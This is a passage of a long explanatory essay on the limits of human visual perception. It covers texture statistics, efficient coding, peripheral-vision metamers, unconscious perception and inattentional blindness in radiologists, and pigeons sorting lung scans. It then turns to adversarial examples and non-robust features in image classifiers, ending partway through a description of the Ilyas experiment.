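Julesz's conjecture failed for 2×2 blocks, but some other arrangements of four cells produce textures that people can barely tell from noise, so the number of cells is a poor guide to what people can see. Tkačik, Prentice and colleagues (2010), in *Local statistics in natural scenes predict the saliency of synthetic textures*, divided the higher-order statistics of natural scenes into informative and uninformative ones. An uninformative statistic is one that simpler statistics already predict, much as a "q" in English predicts the "u" that follows it. People were highly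 sensitive to the informative statistics and barely sensitive to the others.

Hermundstad, Briguglio and colleagues (2014), in *Variance predicts salience in central sensory processing*, then compared the statistics within the 2×2 block. A block can be coloured in 16 ways, but because neighbouring blocks share cells, ten numbers are enough to describe how often each colouring occurs. One gives the overall brightness, four describe pairs of cells, four describe triples and one describes all four cells together.

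The researchers measured how much these statistics vary from patch to patch in photographs of the Okavango Delta in Botswana. They first removed the average correlations between pairs of pixels and converted each patch to equal numbers of black and white pixels, which left nine statistics to compare. Horizontal and vertical pairs varied most, followed by diagonal pairs, the four-cell statistic and then the triples.

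In a separate experiment, four people each made 47,520 forced choices about artificial textures, and their sensitivities fell in the same order as the measures of natural variation. They were worse at seeing the triples than the four-cell statistic, although a triple is the simpler arrangement. Multiplying all the measures of natural variation by one common factor brought them close to the human sensitivities, with a match of at least 0.987 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Any two lists of positive numbers match to some extent on this scale, but shuffled data matched this closely at most three times in 10,000.

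Rats and humans show the same order of sensitivity to the three statistics that *Rat sensitivity to multipoint statistics is predicted by efficient coding* tested. Both are most sensitive to horizontal pairs, then to the four-cell statistic, then to triples. The human order is therefore unlikely to come from reading or from looking at pictures.

Tesileanu, Conte and colleagues, in *Efficient coding of natural scene statistics predicts discrimination thresholds for grayscale textures*, extended the comparison to textures with three shades of grey. Variation in natural scenes again predicted which second-order statistics people would see best. People saw patterns beyond second order so poorly that the researchers could not measure a reliable threshold in most cases. Julesz's conjecture therefore still roughly holds for most textures of this kind.

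### Efficient coding

The proposed explanation is *efficient coding*, the hypothesis that evolution and experience have fitted the limited capacity of the nervous system to the signals that carry most information about the surroundings. Hermundstad and colleagues use a simple model in which each statistic has its own channel:

output = gain × (signal + input noise) + output noise

A channel's gain is how strongly it amplifies its signal, and the total output of all channels is limited. The best way to divide the gain among the channels depends on which noise is larger.

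If most of the noise enters at the output, amplifying a weak signal first makes it easier to distinguish from the noise. Strong signals require less amplification, so it is best to reduce them and amplify weaker ones. This account fits the optic nerve fairly well. Natural scenes contain more contrast at coarse scales than at fine ones, so the coarse signals that carry gradual shading would be reduced, which would explain why people see it poorly.

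The policy reverses if most of the noise enters with the signal, because amplification then raises both. The cortex faces this problem when it estimates a statistic from a small patch. Of 100 blocks of pure noise, about 40 to 60 will be even by chance. A statistic that rarely falls outside that range in nature does little to distinguish grass from bark, and amplifying it mostly amplifies chance variation. *Efficient processing of natural scenes in visual cortex* explains that a channel with a weak signal should get less gain in this case. Sensitivity should therefore rise with natural variation, as Hermundstad and colleagues found.

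Human sensitivity to the statistics varies severalfold, whereas an ideal observer with the same small patch would be equally sensitive to all of them. Chance alone therefore cannot explain the ranking. Efficient coding accounts for the difference by adding the limit on total output.

However, the two versions of this explanation make opposite predictions, so the human ranking supports it only if input noise dominates in the cortex. Hermundstad and colleagues give good reasons to expect this but did not record from the cortex. The fit is also incomplete, because the four-cell statistic in natural scenes varies two to six times as much towards even blocks as towards odd ones, yet people are at most 1.2 times as sensitive in one direction as in the other. The researchers suggest that the brain may use a simple mechanism that treats the two directions alike. Finally, the explanation is based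 only on natural scenes. A statistic that is nearly constant on a savannah may vary usefully in other images, such as microscope slides, and people would have no particular sensitivity to it.

### Making an image from its statistics

Describing photographs requires richer statistics than describing small grids. Javier Portilla and Eero Simoncelli developed a widely used set, which includes the distribution of brightness but mostly describes the responses of filters to edges and bars of particular sizes and orientations. These filters respond much like neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex. *Demystifying visual awareness* describes the main step, in which the program maps each filter's responses, multiplies pairs of maps point by point and averages the products over a region. A high average for the horizontal and vertical maps, for example, suggests that the region contains corners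 or crossings, but does not show where they are.

To see what such a set of statistics leaves out, researchers build a new image that shares them:

1. Measure the statistics of the original image x. Call the resulting list M(x).
2. Fill a new image y with random noise and measure M(y).
3. Add up the squared differences between the two lists, (M(x) − M(y))².
4. Calculate whether making each pixel slightly lighter or darker would reduce this sum, and adjust all the pixels accordingly.
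5. Repeat the last two steps until the sum is close to zero.

The procedure resembles training a classifier, except that it adjusts the pixels of an image instead of the weights of a network. It also works on the internal activity of a neural network, and the resulting images are called model metamers.

Portilla and Simoncelli's method can generate a convincing new image of gravel by matching the statistics of a gravel photograph, though the stones are in different places. The method does much worse with a house, because the statistics capture which kinds of edges occur together but not the overall layout. *Textures vs Non-Textures* found that the images people regard as textures are largely those that the method reproduces well.

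The statistics leave out something that people see, even for textures. In *Invariant texture perception is harder with synthetic textures*, people had to match samples of the same texture, sometimes under different lighting. They did worse with synthetic versions than with the original photographs, even when the lighting stayed the same.

### Crowding and peripheral vision

A letter seen away from the centre of gaze is harder to identify when other letters surround it, an effect vision scientists call *crowding*. According to one influential theory, peripheral vision represents everything as texture by averaging filter responses over regions that widen with distance from the centre of gaze. Several letters may fall into one region, and the average then preserves their strokes but not which stroke belongs to which letter.

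*Opposing effects of selectivity and invariance in peripheral vision* confirmed an odd prediction of this theory. Larger patches made it easier for people to tell two different textures apart, but harder to tell apart two samples of the same texture. An average over a larger area lies closer to the texture's typical value, so bark becomes easier to distinguish from gravel, but two patches of gravel look more alike.

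In 2011 Freeman and Simoncelli applied the theory to whole scenes. They synthesised images that matched a photograph's texture statistics within many overlapping regions, whose widths were proportional to their distance from the centre of gaze. Near the centre, the regions were tiny and the images matched the photograph closely. Further out, the images were badly scrambled, and in one a woman's face dissolved into the spray of a fountain.

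Four observers looked at the centre of the screen and saw two synthetic versions of the same photograph for 200 milliseconds each, then a repeat of one of them, and had to say which one was repeated. When the regions were no wider than about 48% of their distance from the centre, the observers could only guess. In monkeys, neurons in V2, the area after V1, respond to regions about 46% as wide as their distance from the centre, so Freeman and Simoncelli concluded that the loss probably occurs in V2. *Representation of naturalistic image structure in the primate visual cortex* (Movshon and Simoncelli, 2015) also supports a location beyond V1, reporting that V1 neurons are relatively insensitive to the statistics of such textures.

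The statistics also predicted crowding. Freeman and Simoncelli synthesised images from rows of three letters, using regions half as wide as their distance from the centre. When people looked directly at these images, they recognised the middle letter about as often as when they saw the original letters out of the corner of the eye.

### Comparing synthetic images with the photograph

Freeman and Simoncelli's observers compared synthetic images only with each other, not with the original photograph. In *Image content is more important than Bouma's Law for scene metamers*, Wallis and colleagues (2019) had people compare synthetic images with the photograph. People often noticed the difference, especially when the photograph showed distinct objects rather than a texture. Bouma's Law is a rule of thumb that letters make each other harder to recognise when they are closer together than about half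 their distance from the centre of gaze.

Wallis and colleagues accept that texture statistics may keep enough information to explain how well people perform many tasks in peripheral vision. But they argue that the statistics do not capture what a scene looks like, at least when averaged over regions as large as those Freeman and Simoncelli used. That makes the agreement with V2 weaker evidence, because it depends on a region size that came from comparing synthetic images with each other.

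Broderick, Rufo and colleagues (2026), in *Foveated metamers of the early visual system*, showed how much the choice of comparison matters. They used 20 photographs and simpler statistics: average brightness, and the average strength of contrast at each orientation and size. Eight people looked at the centre of a very large image, which appeared twice for 200 milliseconds with a half-second gap, and said whether the left or right half had changed. For the contrast statistics, the widest regions at which people could only guess were:

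| Images compared | Starting point for synthesis | Width of region, as a share of distance from centre |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph and synthetic image | Noise | 6.5% |
| Photograph and synthetic image | Another photograph | 6.8% |
| Two synthetic images | Other photographs | 11.4% |
| Two synthetic images | Noise | 25.2% |

The last figure is close to Freeman and Simoncelli's result with similar statistics, but it is almost four times the first figure. Only one person, who was also an author, made the comparisons that started from photographs, so those two figures are less certain.

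The difference was even larger when the images were matched only for brightness. People could tell a synthetic image from the photograph unless the regions were narrower than about 1.7% of their distance from the centre, but the one observer who compared synthetic images with each other could hardly ever tell them apart, however wide the regions were. The synthetic images had kept the fine grain of the noise they started from, and different samples of noise look much alike. Two synthetic images can therefore be metamers of each other without either being a metamer of the photograph.

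### What a metamer experiment can prove

A single pair of matched images that people can tell apart proves that the set of statistics leaves out something people can see. Failure to tell pairs apart supports a conclusion only about the images tested, because a great many images share the same statistics and the synthesis procedure samples them unevenly.

Where people look matters at least as much. Broderick and colleagues used images that differed greatly from the originals, and anyone who looked straight at the scrambled parts could see the difference. People can recover information that peripheral vision discards by moving their eyes. But they still struggle to see a slight excess of even blocks when they look straight at it for as long as they like.

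Longer viewing can improve scores without changing the point at which images become indistinguishable. When Freeman and Simoncelli doubled the viewing time to 400 milliseconds, or told observers where the images differed most, accuracy generally rose for images people could already tell apart, but the region width at which they began guessing did not measurably change. Practice may change the limit itself, since several days of intensive training can reduce the distance at which letters crowd each other. Victor and colleagues trained their observers for two to three hours, until their scores stopped improving, before collecting data.

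Memory may also limit scores. Broderick and colleagues acknowledge that some of the difficulty in their experiment may have come from having to remember the first image across the gap. The brain can retain information even about objects that people cannot identify. According to *The Role of Uniform Textures in Making Texture Elements Visible*, several stages of visual processing preserve such information when objects are crowded.

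## What people look at but do not consciously see

A pattern can affect people's vision even if they never consciously see it. The clearest evidence comes from after-effects. After staring at high-contrast stripes, people become less sensitive to faint stripes of the same orientation, and stripes at a slightly different angle look rotated further from the first stripes than they are. He and MacLeod (2001), in *Orientation-selective adaptation and tilt after-effect from invisible patterns*, used stripes so fine that observers could not distinguish them from a uniform field. Observers still needed more contrast to detect test stripes with the same orientation as the unseen ones than to detect stripes at right angles to them, and the unseen stripes' orientation also affected how tilted a test pattern looked.

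V1 is the first stage of human vision at which many cells strongly prefer one orientation. Information about the unseen stripes' orientation must therefore have passed through the lens, the cones and the optic nerve, so at least part of the limit on seeing fine detail lies in the cortex. Blur from the eye's optics also limits the detail people can see.

The same approach works for patterns that change too fast to see. Falconbridge, Ware and MacLeod (2010), in *Imperceptibly rapid contrast modulations processed in cortex*, swapped the light and dark parts of a fixed pattern so quickly that the pattern disappeared. Observers still adapted to it, and the researchers again traced the effect to the cortex.

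### Reading an unseen orientation from brain activity

Haynes and Rees (2005), in *Predicting the orientation of invisible stimuli*, looked for such signals directly with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen. fMRI divides the brain into blocks a few millimetres wide, called voxels. Regions of V1 that respond most to similar orientations lie only about half a millimetre apart, so every voxel contains cells tuned to all orientations. But because the mixture is slightly uneven, a voxel may respond a little more to left-leaning stripes than to right-leaning ones.

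Haynes and Rees trained a classifier to combine these small biases and tested it on brain images not used in training. When people looked at clearly visible stripes, the classifier correctly identified the orientation from a single two-second measurement about 60% of the time with the best voxel alone and about 80% of the time with 20 to 50 voxels.

The researchers then hid the stripes by flashing them for 17 milliseconds, leaving the screen blank for another 17, and showing a mask with lines in both orientations for 167. This cycle repeated in 15-second blocks with the same stripes each time, so a single glimpse would have been enough to answer correctly. At the end of each block, four participants said which way the stripes leaned, and they were right 50.3% of the time. The classifier, using 100 voxels from V1, was right about 57% of the time.

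The advantage was small and so was the group, but the classifier did better than chance for every participant. Participants made a forced choice, so caution cannot explain their scores. Haynes and Rees conclude that V1 activity that distinguishes two stimuli is not enough to make a person aware of the difference.

Their experiment is weaker evidence about where the signal fades. The classifier could not reliably identify the hidden orientation from V2 or V3, the next visual areas, but it also did worse in those areas when the stripes were visible. Some of the decline may therefore reflect how well fMRI picks up orientation in each area. A classifier can also detect information that the brain does not use. The after-effects are evidence that the brain does use orientation information from unseen stripes, because in those experiments an unseen orientation changed what people saw.

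### Colour flicker in the cortex

If red and green lights of equal brightness alternate 25 or more times a second, people see one steady colour. In *Human visual cortex responds to invisible chromatic flicker*, Jiang, Zhou and He (2007) compared the brain's responses to this flicker and to a matching steady light. Many visual areas of the cortex responded differently to the two. The exception was VO, an area on the underside of the brain that contributes to colour vision. The flicker signal therefore travels well beyond the eye, and probably well beyond the primary visual cortex (V1), before the brain filters it out.

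DiNuzzo, Mangia and colleagues (2022), in *Perception is associated with the brain's metabolic response to sensory stimulation*, compared the brain's responses to flicker that people could and could not see. They showed a checkerboard whose coloured squares alternated between red and green, either 7.5 times a second, which people saw, or 30 times, which looked like steady yellow. When participants had to guess whether the yellow was actually steady, they were right 52% of the time. The researchers lowered the contrast of the slow flicker until both versions produced the same blood-oxygen response in V1. In the areas after V1, the response to the visible flicker was about 50% larger than the response to the invisible one. Lactate, a by-product of breaking down sugar, also rose by 28% in V1, but only during the visible flicker.

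Blood oxygen in an area mostly reflects the signals that arrive there, so DiNuzzo and colleagues infer that both kinds of flicker reached V1 equally strongly but that V1 passed on less of the fast flicker. However, the two flickers differed in speed as well as visibility, and speed alone might explain the results. A better test would use a single flicker rate near the limit, which people see on some trials and miss on others.

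Signals that reach the cortex without awareness may also have limited effects. *No attentional capture from invisible flicker* reports that a brief flickering cue drew people's attention to its location only when they could see the flicker. The paper also questions an earlier experiment in which supposedly invisible flicker attracted attention. The effect in that experiment took at least 300 milliseconds to appear, which is long enough for people to find and look at any slightly visible part of the flicker.

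### Gorillas

People whose attention is elsewhere also miss things that are easy to see. Psychologists call this *inattentional blindness*. *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* describes an early demonstration by Neisser and Becklen, who showed people overlapping transparent videos. Of the participants counting one team's basketball passes, 79% missed a woman with an umbrella walking across the screen. In the famous 1999 version by Simons and Chabris, participants counted passes while either a woman with an umbrella or a person in a gorilla costume walked through the game. They missed the intruder 46% of the time.

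Experts miss things this way too. In 2013 Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked radiologists to search chest CT scans, which show the body as a stack of thin slices, for lung nodules (small growths that may be cancerous). *Inattentional blindness in medicine* calls this perhaps the best-known study of the effect in radiology. Each radiologist searched five sets of images, one of which contained a picture of a gorilla, and 83% failed to report it, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Missing more than the gorilla in the reading room*. Eye-tracking showed that most of those who missed the gorilla had looked straight at it.

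Radiologists can miss real disease when they are searching for something else. When 50 radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules, 66% did not report a breast mass 9.1 centimetres across. Among 30 others who were looking for a wider range of abnormalities, only 3% missed it. The two groups presumably had equally good eyesight, so the difference must have come from what they were looking for.

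Many researchers have concluded that people in these experiments have no awareness of the unexpected object. They base this on the answer to a single question, usually whether the person noticed anything unusual. The conclusion may be too strong, because a yes/no answer depends on how sure people need to be before they say yes, as well as on how well they can detect the object.

### Correct answers from people who noticed nothing

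Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, tested that conclusion in five online experiments with over 25,000 participants. In the first, people judged which arm of a briefly shown cross was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line appeared with the cross for a fifth of a second, at the left or right edge of the display. The researchers asked everyone whether they had noticed anything unusual, then told them there had been a red line and asked which side it was on.

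Of 374 participants, 107 said they had noticed nothing unusual, and 63.6% of those 107 chose the correct side. In the second experiment the line could be red or blue, and 58.5% of the people who denied noticing anything named the right colour. In a third experiment, 5,296 participants said how confident they were in their first answer. Even the 204 who were highly confident that they had noticed nothing did better than chance at choosing the side (d′ = 0.34, or about 60% correct).

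In the last two experiments, participants had more time to see the extra shape than in the earlier ones. They counted how often moving squares bounced off the sides of a box while the shape crossed the display for five seconds. In the final and largest experiment, people who denied noticing the shape could still report its colour and form better than chance, but not its location. But the effects were tiny. A d′ of 0.12 for colour and 0.23 for form means about 52% and 55% correct, so almost everyone in this group was close to guessing.

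Each participant could face only one surprise, so Nartker and colleagues pooled the answers as if they came from one "super subject". This makes it hard to know what any individual saw. In the first experiment, the 63.6% accuracy could mean that everyone who said no had a weak impression of the line, or that 27% of them knew the side and the other 73% guessed, with half of those guesses correct. The third experiment makes it less likely that a few hesitant people produced the whole effect, but the confident ones could still be a mixture of people who knew and people who guessed.

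### How much a "no" can hide

Suppose an observer says yes on 30% of the trials that contain a signal and on 5% of those that do not. Most answers are no, even when the signal is there. The sensitivity is nevertheless considerable:

d′ = z(0.30) − z(0.05) = −0.52 − (−1.64) = 1.12

Nartker and colleagues also calculate a measure of caution, c, which is zero when the criterion lies halfway between the peaks of the two bell curves and positive when the observer leans towards no:

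c = −½ × [z(0.30) + z(0.05)] = −½ × (−0.52 − 1.64) = 1.08

With the criterion halfway between the peaks, the same observer would detect 71% of the signals and mistakenly report one on 29% of the trials without a signal. If forced to choose which of two places contained the signal, the observer would be right about 79% of the time.

Signal detection theory also predicts that some information remains on the trials where the observer says no. If the internal evidence on trials without a signal averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1, this observer says yes only when the evidence exceeds 1.64. On trials with a signal, the evidence averages 1.12 and falls short of that threshold 70% of the time. On the trials where it falls short, it still averages 0.62, compared with −0.11 on the trials without a signal where the observer said no. A follow-up question can draw on that difference, so the theory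 predicts correct answers even after a "no".

Nartker and colleagues measured this caution by also asking participants who had been shown nothing unusual whether they had noticed anything unusual. In the final experiment, 71% of participants shown the extra shape said yes, compared with 7% of those not shown it. These rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 2 and a criterion (c) of 0.45, which indicates a bias toward saying no. With the same sensitivity and a neutral criterion, 84% of those shown the shape would have said yes, but so would 16% of those not shown it.

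People may hesitate to report an object because they are unsure what they saw or whether it counts as unusual. They may also fear that the experimenter will ask them to identify it or will think they neglected the counting task. On this interpretation, many people who say they saw nothing unusual were faintly aware of the object but did not think their impression was worth reporting.

On the other reading, the people who said no were describing their experience correctly. Their visual systems registered something about the object without their awareness, and this later influenced a guess. In *blindsight*, a well-known precedent, people with damage to V1 deny seeing objects but can point to them or identify some of their features. In signal detection terms, the criterion could be how strong a signal must be to become conscious, rather than how sure a person must be to report it.

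The hit and false-alarm rates do not show which of these readings is right, because signal detection theory does not specify whether the internal evidence is conscious. Nartker and colleagues favour faint awareness, arguing that when people deliberately and correctly judge an object's colour or place, we should assume they consciously perceived it unless there is a strong reason to think otherwise. They also found that the more confident people were that they had noticed nothing, the worse they did on the follow-up question, as one would expect if awareness comes in degrees. But an unconscious signal can vary in strength too, and a stronger one might make people less sure that they noticed nothing. Cautious reporting does not easily explain the 204 confident participants, since a person who suspects they saw something would not usually be highly confident that they did not.

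Some people who reported noticing nothing may have seen the line and forgotten it before they were asked about it. But forgetting cannot explain their correct answers, because people who had lost all trace of the line could only guess. Nartker and colleagues call their conclusion about awareness tentative. They have much stronger evidence that people who report noticing nothing can still have perceived something.

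Reports and forced choices can differ even when nothing surprises the observer. Hesselmann, Hebart and Malach (2011), in *Differential BOLD Activity Associated with Subjective and Objective Reports during "Blindsight"*, hid target images using continuous flash suppression, in which rapidly changing patterns shown to one eye keep people from seeing a picture shown to the other. Observers with normal vision could often locate targets that they reported not seeing. Brain activity also differed between reports of what they experienced and choices of location, which suggests that the two do not measure quite the same thing. The reports of seeing nothing still depended on the observers' criterion for saying they had seen something.

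### Nodules that radiologists look at and do not report

The same dispute matters for medicine, where a missed object may be a tumour. In *Non-Conscious Detection of "Missed" Lung Nodules by Radiologists* (2025), DiGirolamo, Sorcini and colleagues tracked the eyes of six experienced radiologists and six people without medical training as they searched 18 chest scans. Half the scans were normal, and the others contained 16 nodules in total. The radiologists missed 59% of the nodules on average.

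When the radiologists missed a nodule, they still looked at its location for 228 milliseconds on average, compared with 175 for the same places in normal scans, and their pupils were about 7% larger in area. Pupils tend to widen when a person becomes more alert. The untrained participants showed no statistically significant difference on either measure, so DiGirolamo and colleagues conclude that the radiologists had learned through their training to detect nodules without awareness.

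The longer gaze is fairly good evidence that some part of the radiologists' visual processing distinguished nodules from healthy tissue. The evidence from pupils is weaker. The radiologists' difference was only just statistically significant, and the untrained group had a nonsignificant difference almost three times as large in the opposite direction. Such measurements are very noisy with six people in each group. A significant difference in one group but not the other also does not prove that the groups differed from each other.

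It is harder to establish whether the detection was unconscious. According to Radiology Business, DiGirolamo had radiologists left-click on nodules and right-click on places where they had only considered reporting one. The right-clicks help by removing many cases in which a radiologist noticed something and dismissed it. But each radiologist still had to decide which passing suspicions deserved a click, so the criterion problem remains. The case for unconscious detection would be much stronger if radiologists, forced to choose afterwards between two places, could not tell which one contained the nodule, although their gaze had lingered on it.

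A 2016 conference report appears to support the finding with a larger group. Diagnostic Imaging's *Medical Students vs Radiologists in Lung Nodule Detection* describes 12 radiologists and 12 first-year medical students, and again only the radiologists showed signs of unconscious detection. That study also used nine normal scans and nine abnormal ones with 16 nodules, and DiGirolamo's group began collecting data for its 2025 paper in 2014. The two reports may share participants, so it would be unwise to treat them as independent.

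### What pigeons can reveal about human vision

DiGirolamo's group then trained pigeons to sort lung scans (*Animal Cognition*, 2026). The birds watched videos that scrolled through the slices of a scan. Half received food for pecking at abnormal scans and half for pecking at normal ones. Cancer Health reports that the training set had 12 scans, six with a solid nodule. Mugglehead's *Pigeons help prevent radiologists from missing malignancies on CT scans* reports that six of eight birds learned the task.

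The pigeons could also sort scans they had not seen before. According to Behaviorist Book Club's *Assessment & Research*, they also applied what they had learned to emphysema, in which the lung's air sacs are damaged, and to ground-glass nodules, which look like hazy grey patches. In Popular Science's *Pigeons are surprisingly good at detecting cancer*, DiGirolamo says that both look totally different from a solid nodule to the human eye. The article suggests that all three conditions share some visual sign, which the unconscious part of human vision may also detect.

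The experiment supports the first half of that suggestion better than the second. If birds can learn to sort unfamiliar scans, the scans must contain information that distinguishes normal from abnormal lungs, and using it does not require language or medical knowledge. But the three conditions need not share a specific sign. Emphysema makes parts of the lung look darker than normal on a CT scan, while nodules make them look lighter. A pigeon that had learned what healthy lungs look like could recognise both as abnormal.

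The claim about human vision also depends on the premise that a pigeon's visual system works like the unconscious part of a person's. Popular Science and Cancer Health both repeat this premise without evidence. Pigeons and people share many visual properties, but a bird's ability to learn a task cannot show whether people perform it unconsciously. To find out, researchers would have to identify the features the birds use, remove them from scans, and check whether radiologists' eyes stop lingering on the nodules they miss.

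Other experiments show that pigeons and people do not always use the same features. In *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers* (Wasserman, 2015), pigeons learned to distinguish benign from malignant breast tissue under the microscope and to find tiny calcium deposits in mammograms, including in new images. When they had to classify suspicious masses in mammograms, which is also hard for people, they only memorised the training images. The difference is clearer in *Categorization of echocardiograms by humans and pigeons*, where pigeons learned to classify ultrasound videos of the heart when an overlay marked the relevant part, but failed without the overlay, while people succeeded without it. The birds had probably learned to read the overlay rather than the heart, so their high training scores revealed little about how people read the same videos.

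DiGirolamo also hopes to train diagnostic software on radiologists' gaze and pupil size. This only requires those measurements to contain information about nodules that the radiologists' reports leave out. It does not depend on the pigeon research, or even on whether radiologists detect nodules unconsciously.

### Features that people could use but do not

People can overlook a useful feature even when nothing distracts them and they have good reason to look for one. In *Feature blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) asked people to learn to sort unfamiliar objects into new categories. Several features predicted the right category, and the researchers controlled how well each one predicted it. Participants concentrated on shape and overlooked many other features, even some that were better predictors. They typically learned only one feature when several were useful, and often failed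 to learn the categories when overall features such as shape were missing.

Failing to use a visible feature can look like a limit of vision. Suppose an object's shape indicates the right category 80% of the time and a small coloured patch indicates it every time. A person who relies on shape will be right about 80% of the time, however long they practise. They may see the patch perfectly well but never think to use it, especially since shape usually gives the right answer. An experimenter who saw only the scores might instead conclude that the patch was too small or too faint to see.

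An odd-one-out test can show whether people see the patch, and repeating the sorting task after explaining the rule can show whether they can use it to sort the objects. If people pick the odd one out but still cannot sort the objects after the explanation, the patch may be too hard to find or remember while they look at whole objects. Their results are evidence that they cannot see the difference only if they fail the odd-one-out test when nothing distracts them.

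By this standard, the hidden stripes in Haynes and Rees's experiment were invisible under the conditions of the test. The gorilla and the breast mass were visible. It is unclear whether the missed nodules were visible, because a radiologist who fails to report one may have been unable to distinguish it from a blood vessel, or may have seen the difference and given it too little weight.

People's preference for shape usually helps them recognise objects, since a cup remains a cup when its colour or the lighting changes. Malhotra and colleagues argue that this preference limits what people learn even when it is unhelpful. They gave the same kind of task to convolutional neural networks, a common type of image classifier. The networks relied on other features more than on shape, and increasingly so as those features became more predictive, even when earlier training had given the networks a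 bias towards shape.

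## Imperceptible patterns that image classifiers rely on

People could see the features that Malhotra and colleagues' networks relied on, even if they did not think to use them. Classifiers can also use patterns too faint for people to see even when they know where to look, because a computer can add up tiny amounts of evidence from thousands of pixels.

### How a faint pattern can carry information

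In a hypothetical set of grey pictures, each 100 pixels wide and 100 high, half contain a hidden pattern that makes some pixels one grey level lighter and the others one level darker, in a fixed arrangement that looks random. Every picture also contains noise that shifts each pixel independently, with a standard deviation of ten grey levels, so the noise at any one pixel is typically about ten times as large as the pattern.

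A detector that knows the arrangement can find it anyway. It takes each pixel's difference from middle grey, reverses the sign wherever the pattern is dark, and adds up the results. If the pattern is there, each pixel contributes 1 on average, so the total averages 10,000. If not, the total averages zero. The noise adds up more slowly because its ups and downs partly cancel, which gives the total a standard deviation of 10 × √10,000, or 1,000. The sensitivity is therefore

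d′ = 10,000 / 1,000 = √10,000 × 1/10 = 10

A single pixel would give a d′ of 0.1, or 53% correct in a forced choice. With all 10,000 pixels and a criterion of 5,000, the detector makes about one mistake in 3.5 million pictures. This method is called template matching, and *Phase-dependent asymmetry of pattern masking in natural images* notes that it is optimal for detecting a known target in this kind of noise.

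A person who does not know the arrangement cannot calculate that total, and there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ arrangements to try. Whatever the arrangement, the pattern raises the standard deviation of the pixel values from 10 to about 10.05. A program that measured this variation exactly would reach a d′ of about 0.7, but the difference is much too small for a person to see.

Studying the pattern beforehand would not help people much, because they would have to remember 10,000 light and dark pixels and compare each with the right spot in the picture. Their visual systems also add noise at stages ranging from the cones to the decision, according to *A practical approach to the spatial‐domain calculation of nonprewhitening model observers*. Vision scientists express the overall loss as efficiency, which *The empirical characteristics of human pattern vision defy theoretically-driven expectations* defines as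 the squared ratio of human to ideal d′. People can be over 30% efficient at finding a simple shape in a known place. If their efficiency in this example were 0.3%, as Victor and colleagues found for the even texture, their d′ would be about 0.55. They would probably do even worse, because a random arrangement has no long edges or rectangles to help them.

A classifier can learn the template from labelled examples. Suppose a program averages 200 pictures with the pattern and subtracts the average of 200 without it. The remaining noise has a standard deviation of one grey level, which is as large as the pattern, but the difference between the averages still works as a template, with a d′ of about 7. Training a neural network is less direct but can find similar weights.

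Photographs are more complicated because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. When noise has this property, the ideal detector is still a weighted sum of the pixels, as *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise* explains, but it gives more weight to the kinds of variation that are weakest in the noise. Photographs have little contrast at fine scales, so a faint, fine-grained pattern may be relatively easy for a computer to detect, even though people are poor at seeing faint contrast at those scales.

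### Small changes that mislead a classifier

The detector in this example is almost perfect, but anyone who knows its template can change its answer from yes to no by subtracting the pattern from a picture. This changes each pixel by at most one grey level.

Neural networks have a similar weakness. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give a particular wrong answer. Their method, like the one for making synthetic textures, repeatedly adjusts the pixels to bring the image closer to the goal. They called the resulting images adversarial examples, and the change is now called an adversarial perturbation. In one demonstration, a leading network of the time classified altered photographs as ostriches, though they looked the same as the originals. The average distortion was 0.0065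 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), or less than two grey levels out of 256.

Random noise reduced accuracy far less than distortions designed to cause errors. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a classifier still identified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial distortions about one-sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero.

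Many perturbations also misled networks other than the one they were designed for. In one test with images of digits, perturbations calculated for one network caused another, with layers of a different size, to misclassify 20.3% of the images. Stronger random noise caused no errors. Some perturbations also worked on networks trained on entirely different images. These results were a first sign that the weakness was more than an accident of one network's training.

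Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that imperceptible changes to an image can fool networks mainly because networks behave too much like weighted sums. In a weighted sum, thousands of tiny changes can all push the total in the same direction. This explanation is incomplete, because attacks that change the image in many small steps, recalculating the best direction each time, succeed more often than attacks that take a single step. If networks were simply weighted sums, the best direction would never change.

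Goodfellow and colleagues also used such images for training. In *adversarial training*, researchers perturb the training images to mislead the network and train it to give the right answers anyway. This is still the main defence, and networks trained this way are called robust.

Researchers usually call these perturbations imperceptible because they limit how far any pixel may change, often to 8 grey levels out of 255, not because they have tested whether people can see the difference. The limit does not guarantee that an image stays clear to people. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found that standard attacks made about 10% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories, ambiguous or misleading to people as well.

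### Useful features that a small change can reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that perturbations work because they alter patterns that help to classify ordinary images. They define a feature f as any formula that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With two categories, the label y is +1 or −1.

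- A feature is *useful* if y·f(x) is positive on average, so that the feature tends to have the same sign as the label.
- A useful feature is *robust* if that average stays positive even when an adversary changes every image, within the allowed limit, in the way that lowers y·f(x) most.
- A useful feature is *non-robust* if the adversary can make the average negative.

The template detector's total is a non-robust feature. Let f(x) be the scaled total for picture x, and let y be +1 for pictures with the pattern and −1 for those without. The average of y·f(x) is 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. An adversary who may change each pixel by one grey level can move every total by 10,000 in the wrong direction. This changes the average to −0.98, so the feature predicts the wrong label as reliably as it previously predicted the right one.

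Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as incomprehensible to humans, but their definition doesn't refer to human vision. A feature can be robust and still be very hard to see. In the textures of black and white cells, an ideal observer can use a slight excess of even blocks that people hardly notice. This feature is robust because changing each cell by one grey level cannot turn black into white. Conversely, a feature that a tiny change to the image can disrupt may measure something plainly visible, such as the texture of fur. Only tests with people can show whether they see a particular non-robust feature.

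### Training on labels that look wrong

The main experiment by Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features are useful on their own:

1. Train a network on ordinary labelled photographs.
2. Perturb each training photograph until the network assigns it to some other category. A picture of a dog still looks like a dog, but the network classifies it as a cat.
3. Replace the label with the network's answer, so that the picture of the dog now has the label "cat".
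4. Train a new network, from scratch, on these pictures and labels.
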